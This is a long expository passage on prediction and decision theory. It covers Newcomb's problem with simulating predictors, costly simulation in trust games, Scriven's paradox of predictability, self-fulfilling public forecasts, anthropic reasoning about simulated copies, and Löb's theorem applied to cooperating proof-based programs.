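Newcomb's problem needs only one simulator, so the regress need not arise. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which simulation costs money and the simulator also tries to maximize its own payoff. In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including Alice's $100,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and keeps her money.

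Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate Bobble and learn exactly what it will do. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, so she could save the fee by trusting it without simulating. In the equilibrium that benefits both, she simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bobble defects 7% of the time. Defecting succeeds only when Alice doesn't simulate, so it earns Bobble an average of $150,000 × 1/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperating. Bobble's defections cost Alice an average of 7% of $100,000 when she trusts blindly, which equals the fee. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. There is still another equilibrium in which she walks away.

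Lowering the fee to $1,000 would not make Alice simulate more often, because her rate depends on Bobble's payoffs, which stay the same. Instead, Bobble's defection rate would fall to 1%. A predictor with its own interests may therefore choose not to simulate every time, even when the fee is low.

Simulation can also do harm. Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners, one of whom protects his share of the profits with a password. If the other can easily simulate his choice of password, she will steal the money. He foresees this and refuses the partnership, which leaves both worse off.

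All of these results assume that the simulator can predict the other side's coin tosses. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption, so a simulation shows only the probability of each action. The paper uses a similar trust game, in which cooperation earns each side $20,000 and a defection costs Alice $100,000. Once Alice has paid for a simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least five times in six, because her average gain at that rate is zero. The robot's owner has no reason to offer a higher rate. Alice then can't recover the simulation fee, so she doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

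The benefit returns if Alice can also trust the robot partially, with less to gain and less to lose. The owner then has to offer a cooperation rate of about 88% to keep her from switching to partial trust, and both sides profit if the fee is low enough.

An agent faces the same temptation in Newcomb's problem. Suppose P can't foresee A's coin tosses and fills the box whenever A is more likely than not to take one box. If A takes one box 51% of the time, it always gets the million and averages $1,000,490. P mispredicts A's action 49% of the time, even though it simulates A perfectly.

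## Does the ability to defy a prediction make prediction impossible?

An agent that tosses a fair coin makes P wrong half the time, but one that worked out P's forecast and did the opposite would make P wrong every time. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven concluded from this possibility that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows. His argument gave rise to the puzzle known as the paradox of predictability.

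Scriven calls a person contrapredictive if proving the predictor wrong is worth more to him than anything he could gain by choosing on the merits. His theorem applies when such a person chooses rationally between at least two options, knows what information the predictor has, and can work out its consequences before he must choose. Suppose this information correctly implied that he would turn left. He would reach the same conclusion, realise that the predictor had reached it too, and turn right. The information must therefore imply either nothing about his choice or something false about it.

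The agent can duplicate the forecaster's calculation, so nobody has to tell him the forecast. Scriven wrote that "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," so he thought his result was much stronger than the familiar point that some forecasts come true only if the forecaster keeps quiet.

### Enough time for both

The third condition gives the chooser enough time to calculate. The argument also needs the predictor to have enough time, because failing for lack of time would not show that prediction is impossible in principle. Lewis and Richardson objected in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that these two requirements may conflict, since the time each side needs depends on how long the other calculates. Scriven had tacitly assumed that some pair of time limits would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and find no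 reason to accept it. If each side simulates the other step by step, the time inequality in the previous section shows that the premise is false.

They suggest that the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. A predictor with enough time could outlast any given chooser, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that each can outlast the other. Similarly, anyone can name a number larger than yours, but two people can't each name a number larger than the other's.

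Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser who may postpone the choice for as long as the calculation takes. If a chooser can calculate without limit, so can a predictor, and then neither would ever stop, just as A and P never stop when they run each other without a step limit. Lewis and Richardson reply that endless calculation isn't possible even in principle.

### The diagonal program

With programs, the argument can be made exact. Let Q be any deterministic program that reads an agent's text and outputs a forecast, either "one box" or "both boxes". The recursion theorem lets us write an agent D that uses its own text:

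```
D:  run Q on the text of D
    if Q outputs "one box", output "both boxes"
    if Q outputs "both boxes", output "one box"
```

Any forecast Q makes about D is false, and if Q runs forever on D's text, it makes no forecast. This is the previous section's diagonal argument without the time limits. It shows that no deterministic predictor is right about every agent that learns the predictor's output before acting. The conclusion is limited to deterministic predictors because if Q chose its forecast by tossing a fair coin, it would be right about D half the time.

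For every predictor, there is some agent that it gets wrong. Lewis and Richardson accept this, but not Scriven's stronger claim that there is a single agent that every predictor gets wrong. D can defy Q because D's program contains Q, but this gives D no special ability to defy other predictors.

For example, suppose Q is P, which has a limit of a billion steps, and count an empty box as a forecast of "both boxes". Like the slowest agent in the previous section, D simulates P to the end, which takes about 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps, and finds that P ran out of time and left the box empty. D then takes one box, so P's forecast was wrong. But a second predictor with the same code and a limit of 10<sup>10</sup> steps would simulate D to the end and correctly forecast one box. We could write a new agent to defy the second predictor, and a third predictor could then forecast the new agent's choice.

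D doesn't refute P's guarantee, which is that P correctly predicts every deterministic agent that answers within N steps. No such agent can defy P, whether it simulates P or finds a shortcut. If it does the opposite of what it thinks P forecast, it must have got the forecast wrong.

The argument also doesn't rule out hidden predictions. D can't reverse Q's output if it can't obtain it, whether because it lacks Q's text or the time to run it. An agent that has both can compute the forecast even if it is sealed in a box. The argument doesn't apply to agents that don't try to defy predictions, either. P could announce its forecast to the constant one-boxer and still be right.

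Scriven points out that even an agent determined to defy prediction can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions about which of n options he will choose. If one predictor says he will take one box and another says he will take both, and those are his only options, one of them must be right.

### When the agent hears the forecast

Calculating faster doesn't help a predictor if the agent is told the forecast before acting and can defy it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a red light when it receives the forecast "green" and a green light when it receives "red". A Laplacean intelligence, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is an imaginary being that knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its complete state at some moment. Such a being ought to be able to predict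 everything, including the box, but if it has to feed its forecast into the box, the forecast will be wrong.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the difficulty as an equation. Let x be the forecast and a the action, each either 0 or 1. The predictor's task is to make x = a. If the agent hears the forecast, its action is some function of it, a = f(x), so the predictor needs a value for which

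x = f(x).

A solution is a fixed point, a forecast that remains true once its effects are taken into account. For a defiant agent, f turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the equation has no solution.

Everything about the world is still determined in this case. Suppose the predictor outputs 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The agent will then output 1, and the predictor may correctly compute this. But it can't report that prediction through the one output the agent reads, because changing the output to 1 would make the agent output 0.

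For this reason, Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an embedded predictor, which is part of the universe it predicts, from an external one, which isn't. The laws and the initial state already determine both the embedded predictor's forecast, x, and the agent's action, a, so requiring x = a adds a condition that may not hold. An external predictor makes a separate forecast, x\*, which has no effect on the universe. It can work out that x = 0 and a = 1, and set x\* = 1. For programs, a third program can fill this role by simulating both the predictor and the agent and storing its answer where neither can read it.

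With two possible actions, an agent can respond to an announced forecast in only four ways:

| Agent | If told "one box" | If told "both boxes" | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | one box | one box | "one box" |
| Always takes both | both boxes | both boxes | "both boxes" |
| Complies | one box | both boxes | either |
| Defies | both boxes | one box | neither |

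A predictor that must announce which of two actions an agent will take could simulate the agent's response to each announcement and choose one that comes true. This works for three of the four possible response functions. With n possible actions, the proportion of response functions without a fixed point is (1 − 1/n)<sup>n</sup>, which is 25% for two actions, about 35% for ten, and never more than 37%. This suggests that most such equations have a solution, whereas Rummens and Cuypers treat compliance as an exception and expect that there will generally be none. However, real agents needn't be spread evenly over these functions, and a population of contrarians would be much harder to forecast.

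Rummens and Cuypers also reject Lewis and Richardson's reply, arguing that speed is irrelevant once the predictor has to commit itself at a definite time before the action. They are right about announced forecasts. But they treat duplicating a forecast as essentially the same as being told it, and the two are very different for a bounded agent, because hearing a forecast takes a few steps while duplicating it by simulation takes more steps than the predictor used. In Newcomb's problem the closed box hides the prediction, so Lewis and Richardson's objection about time still holds.

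### What does the defiant device prove?

One of Ismael's two explanations for the Laplacean intelligence's failure is that determinism doesn't guarantee that anything inside the universe could know enough to predict everything. A future event depends on everything that might influence it, and an observer could collect facts forever without establishing that it had found every influence. Under relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some influences on tomorrow's events may come from places too distant for any signal to have reached the observer today.

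This may well rule out perfect predictors in our universe, but it can't explain why Q fails, because Q has D's complete text and nothing outside the two programs affects the result. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst makes a similar objection to explanations based on imprecise measurement. If a simple device has a lever that works anywhere within a wide range, small errors needn't prevent anyone from predicting the device, yet it could still falsify an announced forecast. Ismael's other explanation, which does fit programs, is that every route from the known facts to the device's action passes through the forecast itself, so making the forecast interferes with the action.

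Syrakos argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that the paradox shows no failure of prediction. He imagines a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the first slot, the block props up the last domino, and in the second it lets the domino fall. The predictor must put the block in the first slot to signal "fall" and in the second to signal "stand". The predictor can easily foresee what will happen in each case, but can't signal it correctly, because a correct signal would require a propped-up domino to fall or an unsupported one to stand.

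Syrakos gives another example, a short computer program that asks the user for a prediction, true or false, and prints the opposite. Anyone who reads the code knows what it will print for either input. The only impossible task is to enter a prediction that matches the output. This agrees with the equation x = f(x), and it shows why a program that contradicts every prediction it receives is no evidence that deterministic systems are unpredictable. A predictor that has to announce its forecasts to the program still has a real limitation, though, because those forecasts will be wrong.

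Syrakos also argues that a computer can't predict itself even if it doesn't try to defy its own predictions. If it simulated itself at twice real time, its memory at 5 seconds would represent its memory at 10 seconds, which would represent its memory at 20 seconds, and so on, so a finite memory would have to hold an infinite future. The argument assumes that the computer must represent its entire memory, bit for bit, and do so faster than real time. P does neither, since it forecasts one bit of another program's output and can take longer than that program by starting before the game does.

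In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács argues for the much stronger conclusion that no physical agent can predict its own future decisions. Her example is Peter, whose brain is as predictable as a clock. A computer calculates his next decision from the complete state of his brain and shows him the result. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes the brain that will make the decision. If he updates the calculation and reads the new result, his brain changes again. Takács concludes that Peter can't calculate his decision in advance, because he can always contradict the result.

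But a change in Peter's brain doesn't have to change his decision. If he reads on the screen that he will order coffee and still wants coffee just as much, the prediction will come true. The argument's premise is that Peter could defy a prediction, but its conclusion, that no prediction can succeed, would follow only if he always did.

Takács also relies on an argument by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who compares the paradox to Turing's proof that no program can tell, in general, whether a given program halts. She summarizes his argument as showing that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. Turing's proof establishes only that no single method works for all programs. Syrakos notes that one can always find out what a program does in its first trillion steps, and that the undecidable questions are about what it does when the number of steps is unlimited. P only needs to know what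 A does within N steps.

### Public forecasts that come true

Economists faced a milder form of the problem, in which a published forecast can change what people do even if nobody wants to prove it wrong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a separate paper by Herbert Simon argued that a public forecast can still be correct. The main requirement is that people's response be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in what they do.

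Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will receive a share p of the vote, and the announcement changes her share to f(p). The forecast is correct if f(p) = p. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a correct forecast. When the forecast covers several quantities, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result. It states that any continuous function from a solid ball to itself maps at least one point to itself.

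Take f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, so that every ten points added to the forecast cost the candidate five points of support. If the pollster announces 80%, she gets 40%. If the pollster announces 40%, she gets 60%. The correct forecast satisfies

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 53.3%.

The pollster could also find the correct forecast by trial and error, using each result as the next forecast: 80, 40, 60, 50, 55, 52.5, and so on. The error halves each time because the slope is −0.5. With a slope of −2, the error would double each time. A correct forecast might still exist, but the pollster would have to solve the equation to find it.

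Real votes come in whole numbers, so a continuous function is an idealisation. With 1,000 voters the formula gives 533⅓ votes, so the forecast can be right only to the nearest vote. Scriven objected that the method also depends on the pollster knowing two things the voters don't, namely how they would vote without a forecast and how they respond to one. A single well-funded contrarian who found out both could make the method fail.

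Scriven thought that a contrarian could falsify statistical forecasts just as easily as definite ones. If the predictor says that the contrarian will choose an option r% of the time, the contrarian can choose it (100 − r)% of the time. But this response is a continuous function of r with a fixed point at 50, so a predictor who says "50%" will be right.

A response that jumps is harder to deal with. Suppose 54% of voters support a candidate, but some of them, 6% of the electorate, will desert her if the forecast puts her above 50%. She then gets 48% after any forecast above 50% and 54% after any other, so no forecast is correct. If the deserters made up only 3% of the electorate, a forecast of 51% would come true. In economics, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy,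 unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

The defiant agent is the extreme case. Let p be the announced probability that it will take one box. It takes one box if p is below ½ and both boxes if p is above ½. Its actual probability of taking one box jumps from 1 to 0 at p = ½, so unless it randomises there is no fixed point, meaning no forecast that equals the actual probability. If it tosses a fair coin when it hears exactly ½, a forecast of ½ is correct.

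The predictor can randomize its answers even if the agent doesn't randomize its choices. Suppose the agent asks whether it is more likely than not to take one box, then takes both boxes if the answer is "yes" and one box if the answer is "no". If the predictor says "yes" with probability q, the agent takes one box with probability 1 − q. When q is less than ½, one-boxing is the likelier choice, so the predictor should always say "yes". When q is greater than ½, it should always say "no". Only q = ½ is consistent, provided that either answer is acceptable when the probability is exactly ½. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult them, use the same rule. At q = ½ the predictor is right about the odds, but anyone who took each answer as a forecast of the agent's next choice would be wrong every time.

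## Could the agent doing the reasoning be the simulated copy?

An agent that can't work out P's forecast may still influence it. A's reasoning happens twice, first inside P and later in front of the boxes, and the two runs match step by step. Any test A uses to check whether it is inside P gives the same result both times, so A can't tell which run it is in. If it is in the first one, P hasn't filled the box yet, and A's output will determine whether P does.

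The statistician Radford Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson each applied this idea to Newcomb's problem. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulation because any memory might affect the choice. He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind consists of the processes a system carries out, whatever the system is made of. The simulation would then be conscious, and a person facing the boxes couldn't rule out being the simulation. Nozick had supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who sees into both boxes and would surely advise taking both. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend one box.

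In Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), the chooser thinks of a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, counts 27 letters in their names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson calls predicting such choices "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably could also predict everything else about you. He infers that the predictor must contain a copy of you.

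This inference requires a predictor that is reliable however you decide. A commenter objected that the predictor needs to foresee only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether people accept it. Similarly, if agents are programs, predicting one may take much less computation than predicting all of them. A predictor that is right about every agent must be able to find the answer to any yes-or-no computation, because we can write an agent that runs the computation and takes one box if the answer is yes. But to predict the agent that computes a billion-step sum, the predictor can use a short formula instead.

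### The causal calculation

Let s be the probability A assigns to being the run inside P. The table gives the real agent's payoff in each case.

| | A is real, box full | A is real, box empty | A is simulated, real agent takes one | A is simulated, real agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
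| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The gain depends only on which run A is in. On average, taking one box instead of two therefore changes the real agent's payoff by

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is positive when s is greater than 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. Neal sets s at 1/2 in his 2026 paper, which gives an average gain of $499,500. That is half of the $999,000 by which a prompt one-boxer out-earns a two-boxer, because a causal reasoner counts the effect of only one of the two runs.

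The calculation uses these assumptions:

- P runs A's reasoning to make its forecast, and fills the box exactly when that run takes one box.
- A knows this and assigns a probability above 1/1001 to being that run.
- A's observations and its choice give it no evidence about which run it is in.
- In either run, A wants the real agent to get more money and values every extra dollar equally.
- A judges its action by the effects of the run it is in, and treats the other run's action as fixed.

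The last assumption makes this a causal argument. A reader of the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that the argument requires causes to work backwards in time. Neal replied in the comments that we can treat the two runs as two people who each make a decision, and that the simulated person decides before the predictor fills the box. He also thinks this kind of uncertainty is familiar, since someone may know they descend from a famous person without knowing whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

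Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* describes a case where the choice does give evidence about its own effects. The chooser doesn't know whether the predictor has already moved or will move after watching the choice. Intending to take both boxes suggests the predictor has yet to move, which favours taking one, but intending to take only one suggests the predictor has already moved, which favours taking both. A causal reasoner may therefore never settle on an answer. This can't happen with P, because P runs A once whatever A chooses.

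### How probable is it that A is the copy?

With one simulated run and one real one, it seems natural to set s at 1/2. The right value is less clear if P doesn't always simulate the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent, and on heads it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. There is always one real run, and on tails there is also a simulated one.

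This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of the first waking. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it between the two runs, so s is 1/4. "Thirders" count runs, and because there is on average half a simulated run for every real one, they set s at 1/3. Both values are far above 1/1001.

The two methods can recommend different actions if simulation is rare. Suppose P simulates with probability q and otherwise fills the box at random. A halfer sets s at q/2 and takes one box if q is above 2/1001. A thirder sets s at q/(1 + q) and takes one box if q is above 1/1000. On average, one-boxers earn q × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more per game than two-boxers. This is positive when q is above 1/1000, so the thirder has the right threshold. If q is 0.15%, one-boxing earns $500 more, but the halfer takes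 both boxes. At q = 1/1000, P is right 50.05% of the time, which is the break-even accuracy from the first section.

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three imperfect simulations and predicts the majority choice, which makes s equal to 3/4. A's choice inside P then matters only if the other two copies disagree. If A expects every other copy to take one box, its own simulated choice can't change the forecast, so a causal reasoner would rather take both boxes. In Neal's solution, every copy takes one box with a probability of about 99.98%. The copies then disagree just often enough to make the two actions equally good, and the real agent averages eight cents more than $1,000,000.

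Taking both boxes is also stable. If A expects every other copy to take both, it can't change the majority by taking one, so it takes both as well and earns $1,000. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that the policy with the highest average payoff is always stable for a causal reasoner who uses a generalised form of thirding, provided that the predictor responds smoothly to changes in the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. Worse policies can be stable too. In one of their examples, three policies are stable, including the one with the lowest payoff. The theorem doesn't apply if the predictor's response jumps, as it does when the predictor fills the box only if A is more likely than not to take one box. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to being a simulated copy always makes the best policy stable.

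### Predictors that classify instead of simulating

Neal describes a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and many other ways. A predictor with church membership lists or bowling scores might predict people's choices with 80% accuracy. One-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. But no copy of the chooser exists, so s is zero and causal decision theory recommends both boxes, as Neal thinks it should. His argument therefore gives a causal reasoner no reason to take one box when the predictor only classifies people. If the chooser isn't sure how the predictor works, even a 1% probability of simulation puts s at about 0.5% for a halfer and 1% for a thirder, enough to favour one box.

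Other predictors fall in between. *notes on can you control the past*, another forum post, suggests that a predictor may run only someone's decision algorithm, a much smaller part of the person. The calculation still applies if that part includes the reasoning about which run this is. Cooper and colleagues also mention the possibility that an agent should identify with anything it expects to act exactly as it does, even if the predictor runs no simulation. That would extend the argument to predictors that use shortcuts, but it is much more controversial than the claim that A might be a run of A.

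### What if A can tell which run it is in?

Suppose the simulated room contains a sign that the real room lacks. A could take one box if it sees the sign and both boxes if it doesn't. P would then fill the box, and the real agent would take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. To predict correctly, a predictor therefore has to give the simulation the same inputs as the real agent, which for a person includes the surroundings. Neal notes that even a broken pencil lead could change someone's decision.

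A weak clue about whether A is real wouldn't change its choice. A starts with even odds of being real, and taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff only if those odds rise above 1,000 to 1. To raise them that far, the clue would have to be more than 1,000 times as probable in the real run as in the simulated one.

In the running example, A can become certain that it is the real run by counting its own steps, because only the real run can reach step N + 1. But by then P has left the box empty, so finding out this way costs A $1,000,000.

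### Whose money does the copy want?

The simulation will probably end soon after the copy chooses, and the copy never spends the money. If the copy cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it values. The agent should then decide as if it were real, and causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are almost the same as the real person's and it never knows that it is a copy. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, because who someone is changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future.

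Critics reply that selfishness of this kind is a preference, and that a theory of choice should work with whatever preferences people have. That objection is fair if the argument is meant to show that every causal reasoner should take one box. But the argument works even if the copy cares only slightly about the real agent. Suppose the copy values a dollar for the real agent at w dollars of its own. With s at 1/2, one-boxing is better if w is greater than 1/1000, or a tenth of a cent. Someone who plans to give the money to charity, as Neal suggested in 2006, has no conflict, because the charity benefits equally whichever run they are in. For a program, the designer can remove the problem by making A maximise the real payout.

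### Copying brains and copying programs

Under quantum mechanics, an unknown quantum state can't be copied without disturbing the original, so a perfect copy of a person is impossible even in principle. But the predictor may not need a perfect copy. Neal thinks it is probably possible in principle to simulate someone well enough to create a similar conscious being, though for some people the copy might well choose differently. That would make the predictor less accurate but wouldn't affect the causal calculation, in which the gain from one-boxing is the same whatever the other run does.

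In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) takes seriously the possibility that chaos and the limits of quantum measurement prevent anyone from copying a mind well enough to predict it. Many puzzles about copies would then not arise, but he warns that the puzzles are not evidence that such copying is impossible.

Neal points out that a predictor could easily duplicate an AI on a standard digital computer, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and get a perfect prediction, as long as the AI receives no outside inputs, such as live video. He doesn't assume that the right choice for an AI is the same as for a person, because it isn't clear whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one. He asks whether a computer that does every operation twice to catch errors would also contain two conscious beings.

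A's payoff doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose A is this program:

```
A:  if the predictor runs this program to make its forecast, let s = 1/2
    otherwise, let s = 0
    if 1,000,000 × s > 1,000 × (1 − s), output "one box"
    otherwise, output "both boxes"
```

The agent can recognise P from the description of the game, since the recursion theorem lets it compare the program inside P with its own text. If N allows time for that comparison, both runs set s to 1/2 and output "one box", and the real agent collects $1,000,000.

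By the four standards of the first section, this program describes P correctly and chooses well without working out P's output. It also doesn't assign a probability to the box being full, because one-boxing costs a real agent $1,000 whether the box is full or empty. The only probability it uses, s, is well calibrated because, over many games, exactly half of its runs take place inside P.

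## Can an agent prove what its predictor will do instead of simulating it?

A proof can get around the time inequality by skipping steps, as the formula n(n + 1)/2 does for a long sum.

Proving what a program outputs can take much more work than running it, though. One way to prove it is to write out the program's state at every step. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that writing out a Turing machine's tape after T steps can take about T symbols, so a proof of this kind needs about T<sup>2</sup>. For a run of a billion steps, that is 10<sup>18</sup> symbols. Proof helps A only if some fact about P makes tracing every step unnecessary. The running example has such a fact, because P runs the same program as A.

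### Acting on proofs about payoffs

A proof-based agent reads the text of the game, including P, and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs a, the payoff is u". It then outputs the action with the highest proven payoff. Slepnev wrote his three-line version of Newcomb's problem for this kind of agent. The agent can recognise the program inside P as its own.

The proof for two-boxing is short. Suppose A outputs "both boxes". P runs A on the same description, so P's run either outputs "both boxes" or reaches the step limit. The closed box is empty in both cases, so A gets $1,000.

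Suppose A outputs "one box" within N steps. A is deterministic, so P's run of A does the same, P fills the box, and the payoff is $1,000,000.

Neither proof traces A's computation step by step, so neither gets longer if A runs for longer. But the second applies only if A finishes within N steps, and A's search for proofs counts toward that limit.

### Löb's theorem

Proof can also resolve cases in which each side waits for the other, thanks to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since statements and proofs can be encoded as numbers, PA can express claims about its own proofs. Let □φ be the statement "φ has a proof in PA".

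**Theorem.** Let S be a formal system that includes PA. If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

The hypothesis requires only that S prove the statement "if φ has a proof in S, then φ is true". The theorem implies that S can do this only when it can also prove φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If φ is "0 = 1", the hypothesis amounts to S proving its own consistency, and the theorem then implies that S also proves 0 = 1.

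The proof uses the diagonal lemma, which lets a statement refer to itself, much as the recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own code. The lemma gives a statement ψ that S proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ is "if this statement has a proof, then φ".

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has one too, because S proves the two equivalent.
2. S can verify any particular proof, so □ψ also has a proof.
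3. Combining these gives a proof of φ. Therefore □ψ → □φ.
4. By hypothesis □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
5. The last line is equivalent to ψ, and S can carry out all the steps so far, so S proves ψ. It then also proves □ψ and, by step 4, φ.

### Two programs that wait for each other's proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the theorem to FairBot, a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they seem certain to defect because neither can go first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch reports that he and dozens of other mathematicians and computer scientists all got the answer wrong at first.

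Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let X be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and Y be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. □X → Y, because the second FairBot cooperates if X has a proof.
2. □Y → X, for the same reason.
3. A proof of "X and Y" yields a proof of each, so □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y).
4. Therefore □(X and Y) → (X and Y).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "X and Y".

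So both proofs exist, and each FairBot finds the one it searches for. FairBot also never cooperates with a defector, if PA proves only true statements. Barasz and colleagues contrast FairBot with a program that cooperates only with exact copies of its own text. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems.

Mutual defection would also be consistent, but FairBot's rule favours cooperation because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a program with the opposite rule, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program both defect if they can search long enough proofs, even though the rule sounds more generous, because each proves that the other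 will defect.

The same reasoning rescues the pair of programs that ran each other forever. Replace each simulation with a search for a proof:

```
A:  if there is a proof that P fills the box, output "one box", otherwise output "both boxes"
P:  if there is a proof that A outputs "one box", fill the box, otherwise leave it empty
```

Steps 1 to 5 apply unchanged if X is "A outputs 'one box'" and Y is "P fills the box". A takes one box, P fills it, and A has proved P's output before acting. This result depends on A's rule as well as on the proof. An agent that can prove more than its predictor may conclude that it should take both boxes once it knows the closed one is full, which is the agent-simulates-predictor problem.

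### Proofs of limited length

If no proof existed, these programs would search forever. A bounded agent has to stop, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. Let □<sub>k</sub>φ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters". His version of Löb's theorem is as follows.

**Theorem.** Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log k. If S proves that □<sub>f(k)</sub>p(k) → p(k) for every k, then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

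This version assumes that S can verify proofs efficiently. If a proof has ℓ characters, S must be able to prove that the proof exists using at most a constant multiple of ℓ characters. If verification takes more characters than that, f has to grow faster.

Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate, and let f(k) = k. A FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit, so the hypothesis holds. Therefore, two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits, as long as both limits are large and each program allows for longer proofs when its opponent's text is longer.

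The proof the FairBots need is much shorter than k when k is large. One general proof of some fixed length n covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k mostly means writing k in binary, and Critch bounds the total at 2n + log<sub>2</sub> k characters plus a constant. If n were a million, the proof would take about two million characters, well under a limit of a trillion.

Nobody has calculated the threshold. Levine lists it as an open problem and indicates that Critch's original argument needs a repair. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since proved the cooperation result for a fully specified proof system, with the proof checked in Lean. It proves that a polynomial of degree 16 bounds the work of verification, rather than assuming that this work grows linearly, and shows that the polynomial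 bound suffices. But this bound guarantees little at realistic sizes. Even with every constant set to 1, (log<sub>2</sub> k)<sup>16</sup> stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup>. The actual threshold could be far lower.

A short proof can also take a long time to find. The programs of Critch and colleagues try every string of characters in alphabetical order. With only two characters, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of length 100, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 40 trillion years. Critch and colleagues point out that their theorems hold for any search order. If each program tried the known proof first, both would finish in a fraction of a second.

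### What short proofs miss

It can be harder to prove that a search fails than that it succeeds. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a diagonal program, given here in the terms of Newcomb's problem:

```
search for a proof, of at most k characters, that this program outputs "both boxes"
if the search succeeds, output "one box"
otherwise, output "both boxes"
```

If the search succeeded, it would have found a proof of a false statement. In a system that proves only truths, the search therefore fails and the program outputs "both boxes". Proving that it does so takes more than k characters, and one such proof works by ruling out every candidate proof of k characters or fewer in turn. How much longer such proofs have to be is an open question in general.

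An agent may therefore be able to prove that its predictor's proof search succeeds, but not, within the same limit, that it fails. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 pairings of 12 programs, and the other nine depend on whether proofs that a search fails fit within the limit. Barasz and colleagues had found the same difficulty in unlimited searches with PrudentBot, a program that also checks whether its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PA can't prove that its own searches fail unless its consistency is added as an axiom, so PrudentBot makes this check in PA with that axiom added.

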